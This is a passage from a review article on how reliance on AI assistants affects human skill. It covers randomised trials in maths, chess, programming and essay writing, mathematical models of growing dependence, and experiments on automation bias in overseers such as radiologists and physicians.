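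The Polish researchers found the drop only by reviewing written reports of past procedures, starting several weeks after the study period ended.

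## Learning new skills with an assistant

Most of the endoscopists in the colonoscopy studies knew how to find polyps before AI arrived. Students and new employees often have an assistant before they have the skill, so they risk never learning it, which is called never-skilling. Researchers have tested this in several randomised trials, with opposite results.

### Answers or hints in maths lessons

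In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of a chatbot among nearly a thousand high-school maths students in Turkey. They randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups. In each session, students revised earlier material by solving practice problems, then took an exam without any help.

One group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. The control group had only their notes and textbook.

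| Group | Practice grades, compared with controls | Exam grades, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (gives answers) | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor (gives hints) | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

The 17% loss is a percentage of the control group's average grade. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts the same loss at 0.19 standard deviations, which would move an average student down to about the 42nd percentile.

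GPT Base also made mistakes. According to PsyPost, students copied its wrong answers onto their practice sheets without fully understanding the material and misjudged how much they had learned.

Students with GPT Tutor avoided the loss. They solved more than twice as many practice problems as the control group, but KQED reports that they did no better on the test. They may have done slightly worse, by too little for the trial to detect.

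Random assignment makes it likely that the tools, rather than differences between the students, caused the gap in exam scores. It is less clear which feature of the tools mattered. GPT Tutor withheld answers, but it also included input from teachers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and that input may have made its help more accurate. Testing a chatbot that freely gave correct answers would show how much of the harm came from receiving answers and how much came from errors. Students took the exam right after the practice, so the trial didn't measure how long the loss lasted.

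### A button that reveals the best move

Two of the same researchers, Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, worked with Stefanos Poulidis on a longer experiment, *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the participants were 216 chess club members with at least a year of training, about half of them 18 or younger. They practised at home on an app for 12 weeks and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

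All participants played against a chess program set to their level. At critical moments, the app told them that there was a best move but not what it was. After they moved, it confirmed that they had found the best move or explained the one they had missed. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's website, the only difference between the two groups was that one, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move on demand.

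Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players with a button for AI help improved by 30%, while players without it improved by 64%. The gap remained when the researchers tested the players weeks after training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

Players found the button hard to resist. They pressed it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last, although they said they knew it would hurt their learning. When the researchers asked what kind of training they would like in future, 40% picked a version with no tips, the most popular choice.

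The group with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many of them said pressing it made training less rewarding. If improvement is proportional to the number of games, this alone would have cut the gain from 64% to about 49%. Lost practice could then explain a little under half of the gap, and the rest would come from learning less in each game.

Poulidis adds that the harm came from requests for help with positions that were difficult but within the player's reach, while requests about trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. The theory of desirable difficulties predicts this pattern, but players chose when to ask for help, so this part of the evidence is only correlational. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study were harmed less, but stronger players were not.

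Poulidis and colleagues conclude that learners should not control when they get help. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the two groups also got different kinds of help. Players who could press a button for help were shown solutions, while the automatic alerts given to the other group never revealed a move in advance. A third group with a button that offered only hints would have separated the effect of control from the effect of seeing solutions.

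Glessmer points out that both groups learned more than players outside the study, so even the group with the button may have benefited from the app. But people who volunteer for 12 weeks of extra training would probably have improved faster than other players anyway.

### Engineers learning a new code library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, with instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant that could write complete solutions, and they could decide how to use it. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

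Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average quiz scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. The gap calculated from the paper's figures is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points. The effect is still large (d = −0.74), but with only 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.2 to −1.3.

The assistant helped people finish but didn't make them significantly faster. Everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four people in the control group ran out of time.

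The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. The typical control participant ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user, so the control group got more practice debugging. Among people who used the assistant's code, those who typed it out themselves scored about the same as those who pasted it, so typing the code evidently didn't help them learn.

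More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The control group scored higher at every level of experience. So never-skilling is a risk for experts too, because they become novices again when they start using an unfamiliar tool.

The study's conditions may have encouraged people to delegate. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone the same $150, whereas an engineer who has to maintain the code has more reason to understand it. But the assistant only answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with agents that write and test whole programs, because these leave the user less to do.

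In a study with 120 participants, Barcaui (2025) found that people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a surprise test 45 days later than people who had studied in the traditional way. Their scores were 11 percentage points lower, according to Fan.

### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes also randomised access, but they found a benefit. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. One group could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open on their screens. The other could use the web but not AI. Supervisors watched both groups.

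Everyone took a five-question test without AI immediately afterwards. The control group averaged 56.3%, and students who had had access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead on ten new questions. They also wrote a second essay that day without AI, which graders rated higher for style and relevance, with no significant difference in accuracy, organisation or use of evidence.

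These estimates are imprecise. The p-value of 0.034 for the first test implies a 95% confidence interval from almost no gain to about half a standard deviation. Students with AI access were also more likely to cheat on that test (roughly 17% versus 5%). Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating could account for up to about a third of the immediate gain, but cheating doesn't easily explain the AI group's lead a week later.

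Access to AI did not change how long students worked, but they spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task more, rating it 0.66 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Students with the lowest grades benefited least, gaining almost nothing.

Students who had been allowed to use AI judged its effect on their own scores fairly accurately. They estimated it at 3.8 points on average, while the control group thought AI would have added 25.

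Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that AI raises learning in general. Students in their study who finished early had to wait for the session to end, so they had little reason to rush. In ordinary coursework, many students use AI to save time, and they may learn less overall even if they learn more per minute.

They compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. But many of those experiments used tools built or restricted for teaching, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary chatbots. It may also be too high if trials with good results are more likely to be published. Fan cites a separate meta-analysis of AI in maths education that found strong signs of this bias.

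### Call-centre agents and patent lawyers

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer-support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more issues on average, and novices gained the most. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) reports that during outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

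An outage is a good test in some ways because it interrupts real work and nobody chooses when it happens. Losing a tool without warning usually makes people look less skilled than they are, so any improvement during an outage is stronger evidence of learning. But comparing agents with their earlier selves can mix up what they learned from the assistant with what they would have learned on the job anyway. Finishing chats faster also doesn't necessarily mean handling them better.

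Yao also describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) with patent lawyers. AI improved the lawyers' drafts while they had it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly than in the control group. Autor and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up learning for some junior lawyers and replaced it for others.

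### Which part of the work the assistant takes over

These results may differ because AI harms learning mainly when it does the thinking that a later test requires. GPT Base could solve maths problems for students, who then had to solve more in the exam. The assistant in the Trio experiment spared people most of the debugging, and they did worst on questions about debugging. At Middlebury, ChatGPT could write the essay, but the test covered facts and mechanisms, which students could learn from an explanation or even from an essay ChatGPT had written.

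The Middlebury students who had practised writing less did no worse on their second essays a week later, which seems to contradict this account. But undergraduates have been writing essays for years, so missing part of half an hour's practice makes little difference to them, whereas people new to Trio had only half an hour's practice in total.

The two control groups also spent their time differently. In the Turkish trial, the control group solved the kind of problem they would face in the exam, which is excellent preparation. The Middlebury control group spent more than half their time drafting, editing and taking or organising notes, which is a less direct way to prepare for a factual test. Students could therefore learn less with an assistant than by practising exam problems, but more with the same assistant than by drafting and note-taking.

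However, people who work without AI can do better on tests of knowledge. Yao cites experiments by Melumad and Yun (2025) in which people who learned from AI summaries gained shallower knowledge than people who used web search, because the model had combined the information for them.

The call-centre result is harder to reconcile with the other findings, because agents seem to have learned from the assistant's ready-made replies. Perhaps agents learn from good replies when similar questions keep coming up and they have to read each suggestion before sending it. If so, people can still learn when they are given an answer, provided they study it.

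### When people choose their own style of use

Many researchers conclude that AI helps people who ask it to explain and harms people who ask it to do the work. The most vivid evidence for this comes from Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings. Shen and Tamkin sorted the people who had an assistant into six groups by how they used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
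|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

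The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the control group, and the 12 in the last three averaged 33%. That 36-point difference is suspiciously large. Given how widely scores varied, ranking people by score and splitting the list in half would produce a gap of about 33 points.

The patterns therefore separate high scorers from low scorers about as well as the scores themselves do. The style of use could have caused all of this difference only if ability, experience and effort hardly mattered. Shen and Tamkin defined the patterns after the experiment, and because the groups had only two to seven people, some of the differences are probably due to chance.

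Comparing the more successful half of the AI users with the whole control group is also misleading. The people who asked about concepts may have been curious or able programmers who would have scored well above 67% without an assistant. If so, using one lowered even their scores.

The Middlebury results only partly support the simple lesson. Contractor and Reyes classified 49% of the students who used AI as working with it, for example by asking for explanations, and 32% as having it do the work. While AI was available, students who had it do the work produced much better essays than the control group, but that advantage was gone a week later. On the delayed knowledge test, students who worked with AI scored 0.29 standard deviations above the control group and those who had it do the work scored 0.19 above, but neither difference was statistically significant. The test therefore gave no evidence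 that students who had AI do the work learned fewer facts than students without it.

Skill affects how people use AI, so comparisons between people who use it differently are unreliable. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, analysed 52,000 players on an online chess platform and found that stronger players sought AI feedback more often. Comparing frequent and infrequent users would therefore credit the feedback with some of the skill that players already had. The fraction experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues have the same problem.

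*Borrowed or kept?*, an essay experiment, told people how to use AI. A similar trial with a new skill could bring researchers closer to an answer. It could randomly assign some learners to ask only for explanations and others only for solutions, then test both groups weeks later. The trial would measure the effect of the rule rather than of how hard people think, but the rule is the part a teacher or employer can set.

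### Large studies without random assignment

Strömberg, Lei and Wu, in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7–12 for 30 months. They compared the change in students' results after starting to use AI with the change over the same period among students who had not yet started. Homework scores rose by 18%, while scores on monthly exams without AI fell by 20%. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports that the loss on entrance exams took about two years to reach its full size of 18–24%.

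AI users did as well on exams as non-users when they spent as long on homework. The losses were concentrated among those who finished their homework unusually fast, which suggests that they had AI do it. Students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%.

But the entrance-exam losses are so large that they are hard to attribute to AI alone. They amount to 1.3–1.5 standard deviations, enough to drop an average student into the bottom tenth, and are about seven times the loss in the Turkish trial. Two years of outsourced homework could well do more damage than a few revision sessions with AI. However, students chose when to start using AI, and some may have started because they were losing interest in school, so their scores would have fallen anyway. The study also relies on students' own reports of when they started.

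Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs that users were getting code from an assistant: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts overall and fewer quick corrections.

Ordinary users who showed these habits one standard deviation more strongly after ChatGPT's release gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference of 6% of the average gain. The association was not significant among users who had also reached one of two elite contests that ban AI. In one of these, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, recent entrants who had shifted further towards the habits were on teams with slightly higher scores (p = 0.055).

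Yao suggests that the contests' qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, let through people who use it to learn and filter out people who use it to avoid practice. That is plausible, but programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they get better, so at the elite level these habits might reflect growing skill and have little to do with AI. The shift towards them also didn't coincide closely with the release of either ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an earlier coding assistant.

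### Junior jobs as training

People also learn a profession by doing its simpler tasks for pay. If AI takes over those tasks, employers may hire fewer juniors, and there could be fewer experts a decade or two later. Fan cites several economic models of this, along with studies by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) and by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) that found declines in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI. These declines are only indirect evidence of a future shortage of experts, because the firms may have had other reasons to hire less and young people may learn the same skills elsewhere. Training can also break down while junior jobs remain, so a count of those jobs can miss the problem. Yao recounts research by Beane (2019) on the arrival of surgical robots, which put the expert surgeon in control at a console and made trainees' help less necessary. Trainees kept their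 posts, but the approved ways of learning to operate stopped working, and some trainees found other ways to learn.

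## Mathematical models of growing dependence

Small losses of skill would matter more if they compounded. Someone who delegates more gets less practice, and as their own work gets worse, the assistant's work looks better by comparison, so they delegate still more. In 2026 several researchers modeled this loop mathematically to find when it would escalate and when it would fade. Their results depend on assumptions about learning and delegating, and nobody has yet observed the whole loop in the same people.

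The available evidence is limited. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes a two-wave survey by Subramanya and colleagues in which heavier AI use was associated with greater dependence, and greater dependence was associated with a stronger sense of having lost skills. The survey didn't test those skills. In the 12-week chess experiment, players more than doubled their requests for the best move while their play improved, so falling skill can't explain their growing reliance.

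### Practice against disuse

Krakauer's model follows one person over time. Competence, written ι (iota), is the person's unaided performance on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliance, written x, is the share of steps they delegate to the tool. Competence changes at the rate

dι/dt = r(1 − x)(τ − ι) − μxι

The first term represents learning. People learn at rate r, and only from the steps they do themselves, which are a share 1 − x of the total. Their competence cannot exceed τ (tau), the share of the tool's working that a user can reconstruct. This share is close to 1 for a map and low for satellite navigation. The second term represents forgetting, which has a decay rate μ (mu) and increases with the share of steps delegated, x, and with current competence.

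If x never changes, competence settles where learning and forgetting balance:

ι = r(1 − x)τ / (r(1 − x) + μx)

The following values are purely illustrative, with r = 1 and μ = 0.5.

| Share delegated (x) | Share of the tool's working a user can reconstruct (τ) | Competence settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

Heavy delegation lowers skill in this model, but anyone who cuts back regains what they lost. An expert and a beginner who both delegate 20% of the steps end up equally competent. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) finds the same in a similar model, where skill has only one stable level as long as delegation stays fixed.

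### When delegation responds to skill

In Krakauer's second equation, people take up the tool faster when it is more available and their competence is low. They give it up faster when it is less available.

dx/dt = βaσ(ι_c − ι)(1 − x) − (α(1 − a) + ε)x

Here a is the tool's availability, from 0 to 1, and β is how strongly availability draws people to use it. The temptation to delegate becomes strong once competence falls below ι_c. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that is near 0 when competence is well above ι_c and near 1 when it is well below. People abandon the tool at a rate that depends on α when it is unavailable, and at a small constant rate ε whether or not it is available.

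Krakauer chose the baseline values (including r = 1, μ = 1.2, τ = 1 and ι_c = 0.5) rather than fitting them to data. With these values and an availability of 0.6, the model has three equilibria.

| Competence | Share delegated | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | Returns |
| 0.67 | 0.29 | Moves away, up or down |
| 0.19 | 0.78 | Returns |

A person at the high-skill point delegates almost nothing and keeps practising, so they stay there, while a person at the low-skill point delegates most of the work and gets too little practice to improve. The middle point is the threshold between these two outcomes, so two people with identical tools can end up with very different skill levels if one starts just below it and the other just above.

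The loss is also hard to reverse. When availability rises past about 0.87, the competent state disappears and competence drops to about 0.07. Cutting availability back to 0.5 would not restore competence, because the system does not return to the competent state until availability falls below about 0.38. Removing the tool completely (a = 0) would let reliance fade and competence climb back to its ceiling.

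These results depend on how abruptly people start to delegate as their competence falls. At the baseline values, the pull towards the tool rises from 23% of its maximum to 77% as competence falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If it rose only from 35% to 65%, the equations would have a single resting point at every level of availability. Competence would still drop from 0.8 to 0.3 as availability rose from about 0.36 to 0.50, but it would recover along the same path if availability fell again. Krakauer cites experiments on the direction of this response but no measurement of how abrupt it is.

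### Learning before delegating

Prior training matters in the model because there are two stable states. If there were only one, learning a skill before or after getting the tool would affect how people fared along the way but not where they ended up. Krakauer simulated people who were new to a fully transparent tool. Those with no training ended up with low competence once availability passed about 0.38, while well-trained people kept their competence up to about 0.87. He concludes that children should learn arithmetic before they get a calculator, and programmers should learn to code before they use coding agents.

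Huang and Vishnoi also find that early practice protects people, using different equations in which people delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them. They prove that a better AI enlarges the range of starting points from which people end up with low skill. They also prove that AI users eventually perform worse than they would have without AI, but the proof relies on the strong assumption that anyone who keeps practising alone approaches perfect performance and so overtakes any imperfect AI. On tasks where AI outperforms the best-trained people, users could lose their unaided skill and still produce better work than they would have without AI.

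Krakauer's claim that opaque tools harm even experts also rests partly on assumption. He makes τ the ceiling on what anyone can learn, and in the simulations of opaque tools he also lowers people's starting competence to that ceiling. Taken literally, the first equation implies that an expert with competence 0.9 using a tool with τ = 0.3 would get worse with practice, because τ − ι is negative. Krakauer limits the model to people who always work with the tool available, but they can still learn from teachers, books and their own mistakes.

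He places language models twice on his map of tools, as helpful when users reconstruct and check the output and as harmful when they simply accept it. He estimated both positions without data.

Krakauer extends the argument from skill to agency. He argues that if people are unsure what to aim for and a tool is better at working it out, the tool will end up setting the goal, and people will be unable to take back that role. But he assigns the choice of goal to whichever party would finish the task fastest, and he assumes that people can take it back only by learning to reproduce the tool's model in their own minds. People can have authority over work they can't do themselves, as when a company owner dismisses a finance director.

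### The "enrichment paradox"

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) claim to have found the level of AI capability at which human skill collapses. The title comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. In their model, people delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are and when others delegate. People also learn faster the more they already know, so they nearly stop learning when their own skill approaches zero.

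Park and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people who started with a capability of about 0.8 out of 1. People stayed above 0.80 when the AI's capability was below 0.80. With an AI at 0.85 they ended at 0.59 on average, and with one at 0.90 they ended at 0.16. The researchers put the threshold for this decline at about 0.85, and it stayed between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the rates of learning, forgetting and adoption.

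This threshold comes from the simulations. In the equations alone, the fully skilled state stays stable until the AI's capability reaches 1, but random variation pushes simulated people over the boundary sooner. The starting capability of 0.8 probably also matters, since people in the model are drawn to an AI as soon as it is better than they are.

To apply the threshold to real systems, Park and colleagues divide an AI's scores on professional and academic tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 reached 0.86 on this measure in March 2023. But no evidence shows that this ratio is on the same scale as the capability in their equations.

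Their results, for an AI with a capability of 0.9, do not support their claim that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most human capability.

| Tasks people must do unaided | Final capability |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

The 20% rule leaves people with 92% more capability than they would have without it, but they still lose more than 60% of their original capability. They keep more than half only if they do at least 30% of tasks alone.

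Random outages help in the same way, raising final capability from 0.13 to 0.35 when the AI failed a quarter of the time. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm and its workers, and there too a more reliable AI reduces both the need for human skill and the chances to practise it. But workers in this model also learn from the AI's output, so they would learn little from an AI that never worked.

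Park and colleagues tested only part of the enrichment paradox against data. They set the rate of forgetting separately for education, colonoscopy, navigation and aviation, using one result for each, so the model was bound to fit. For education they used the 17% gap in exam grades from the Turkish trial, but that gap reflects students learning less, rather than forgetting what they had learned.

They also fitted the model to maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The fit was close, but they took adoption as given, so they could not show whether falling skill makes people delegate more, the part of the loop that could create a trap. They say that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold or the two stable states.

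### How hard it would be to go back

In Krakauer's equations, people can recover quickly once they stop delegating, because those with the least competence have the most room to improve and learn fastest. Park and colleagues instead model the least competent people as learning slowest, and on that basis warn that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

Their equation implies a less drastic outcome. With their baseline learning rates, people who start from zero and work entirely without AI regain half of full capability in about 92 time steps. The simulations in which people lost their capability ran for 200 steps. The paper gives a recovery time of about 78 steps in one place and about 2,000 in another, and the larger figure seems to omit the increase in learning speed as capability returns. Real people may also relearn an old skill faster than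 they first learned it, because some of its storage strength survives. Neither set of equations includes this effect.

Other people's choices could make it harder to return to unaided work. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population whose members copy more successful peers. An AI user who copies an expert by working without AI performs only as well as their diminished skill allows, and may go back to AI before that skill recovers. In this model, the speed of relearning determines whether a population can return to unaided work at all, while the speed of forgetting determines how easily it becomes dependent on AI.

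A temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, can therefore have lasting effects. In Lambiotte's simulations, the population's dependence did not persist after an advantage of 15 time units, but it persisted in every run after one of 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is roughly four months. Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data, so these durations are only illustrative.

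Lock-in also depends on what AI-assisted work is worth. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) assumes that this work loses value as more people use similar tools and their work becomes more alike. That gives people a reason to work without AI, and a loss of skill locks the population into dependence only if it outweighs this effect. Making AI output more varied could therefore make dependence harder to reverse.

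People in these population models don't think ahead, but *The Capability Transfer* (2026) uses a model by Caosun and Aral in which a decision-maker weighs today's output against future skill. Foresight may not protect workers if someone else makes the decision. *The Capability Transfer* assumes that a manager judged over three years discounts the future at a rate of 0.33, compared with 0.10 for the worker, and so cares less about the worker's future skill.

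### Testing for two stable states

Krakauer grades the evidence for two stable states as "moderate; indirect". The evidence comes from aviation, where pilots who rarely fly by hand lose confidence, come to prefer the automation and so practise even less. He proposes a direct test: make a tool more available to a group until they lose a skill, then make it less available again. If there are two stable states, the skill should return only when the tool is much less available than it was when the skill disappeared.

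Suppose a company teaches employees a low-stakes skill and then lets them use an assistant for it on 40% of days. For a randomly chosen half, it raises the share to 95% for several months and then returns it to 40%. Employees must be free to decide how much to delegate on days with the assistant, because fixing the amount would break the loop in which delegating leads to more delegating.

The company would also need regular tests without AI. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes "AI-off" assessments to track unaided performance. Huang and Vishnoi recommend choosing the unaided tasks at random, since people may otherwise pick the ones they find easy.

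A slow recovery could look like a trap if the experiment ended too soon. Krakauer estimates from the skill-decay meta-analysis that cognitive skills undergo half of their eventual decline in about 48 days, so each stage should last many months. If the two groups' scores keep converging after both are back at 40%, the loss was only slow to reverse. If the scores settle at different levels while both groups have the same access, that would be the first direct evidence of a trap.

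## Skills people need to oversee AI systems

Someone who loses a skill by relying on an AI assistant can still get good work from the assistant as long as it is right. The loss matters more when the assistant is wrong and somebody has to notice. Oversight means monitoring an AI system and correcting or stopping it when it errs. Some parts of oversight depend more than others on practising the task.

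### What an overseer has to do

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out many steps by itself, to check and pay suppliers' invoices. The accountant who oversees it needs five abilities.

| Ability | Example | Does it depend on practising the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what good output looks like | Recognising a correctly recorded payment | Largely, though people can also learn it by judging other people's work |
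| Following what the system is doing | Knowing which invoices it has paid, and why | Partly; it also takes attention and readable records |
| Noticing an error | Spotting that it has paid a forged invoice | Probably, but skill alone is not enough |
| Deciding to intervene | Halting payments while suppliers are waiting | Less; it also takes authority and a sense of what is at stake |
| Taking over | Processing the invoices by hand | Yes, unless stopping the system is enough |

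Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets similar requirements for overseeing high-risk systems. According to the summary in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the acceptance of a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. The list does not include the ability to do the task without the system.

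These rules do not apply yet. According to Sánchez, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The obligations for AI built into regulated products, including most medical devices that use AI, apply from 2 August 2028. Sánchez also warns that someone can satisfy a "human in the loop" requirement by countersigning a recommendation without examining it.

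### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people badly prepared for the work that remains. As Mitchell and colleagues recount her argument, the more a system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on. Yet operators still have to step in when something rare and difficult happens, when they most need those skills and that awareness.

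Researchers call the effect on performance the out-of-the-loop problem, and it can happen to people who have lost no skill. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to move a company's customer records to a new database. If the agent stops after three hours and 200 changes with half the records missing, she won't know what it changed, in what order or why. She therefore can't tell which change to undo, even though she could have done the whole job herself.

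An overseer who has lost track of an AI agent's work can catch up by reading its records, if they are accurate and she has time, but if she has forgotten how databases work, relearning that takes longer.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers plant errors in a system's output to measure how often people notice them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

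| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps probably overstate the harm, because they compare wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice. Correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the test cases, which Sánchez notes is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use.

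In an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, which Sánchez also describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases where the AI missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The absence of a warning can therefore mislead people too, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and a deliberately high number of AI errors.

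AI can still improve screening overall. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. A system that is right often enough can prevent more harm than its uncaught errors cause.

Teaching people about AI's mistakes may not be enough to protect them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

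The physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show whether the course helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the other group.

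Judging their own performance more accurately may not protect people from an AI's mistakes either. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five experiments. In one, 249 people solved logic problems. A tutorial made people who had misjudged their own performance about a third more accurate at judging it, but did not detectably improve answers when the AI was wrong.

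### Whether skill helps people catch errors

If deskilling weakens oversight, people with more skill should catch more of an AI's errors. The mammography results fit this prediction. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many cases correctly as inexperienced ones did.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans where software had wrongly flagged some healthy vessels. They read each scan with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. The three least experienced rated 63% of the wrongly flagged spots as certainly clear without the software, but only 23% with it. The three most experienced gave that rating to 63% both times.

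When working alone, the novices had judged these spots free of aneurysms as often as the experts had, yet only the novices deferred to the software. The experts may have been more confident, or more used to false alarms. With three people at each level, individual differences could also explain much of the result. The novices also had good reason to value the software, which raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%.

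Two of the experiments that Liu reanalysed help to separate knowing an answer from sticking to it. People gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and then answered again. Take the questions on which the advice was wrong. If s is the share that people first answered correctly, and k is the share of those correct answers that they kept, their final accuracy is about

s × k

| | First answer correct (s) | Correct answers kept (k) | Final accuracy | Own mistakes corrected after good advice |
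|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art, 244 non-experts | 51% | 67% | 34% | 31% |
| Dermatology, 223 professionals | 51% | 85% | 44% | 10% |

The dermatology professionals kept more of their correct answers but were also less willing to correct their mistakes when the AI was right. They may have been more stubborn rather than better at telling good advice from bad. The tasks also differed, so the comparison is rough.

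The formula also implies that losing skill weakens oversight even if people don't become more gullible, because they start with fewer correct answers to defend against wrong advice. If k stays at 67% and unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, accuracy under wrong advice falls from about 54% to 40%.

However, skills help little if people don't use them. In a chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, the accuracy of an AI's suggestions dropped from 80% to 20% after the first 20 trials. The players' own first choices did not worsen comparably, but the share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five trials and had recovered only to 33% by the last five.

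People are better at resisting bad AI advice if they find out that the AI has been wrong before. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five questions with a chatbot. The last was the question that each student had been most confident about and had answered correctly, and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer. For some students, the chatbot had also been wrong on all four earlier questions. It persuaded 48% of those who had not learned the correct answers along the way, and 21% of those who had.

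Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment combined feedback with money, whereas Jones and colleagues varied only feedback, so feedback seems to help by itself. Many overseers don't get feedback, though. An accountant, for example, may never learn that an invoice was forged.

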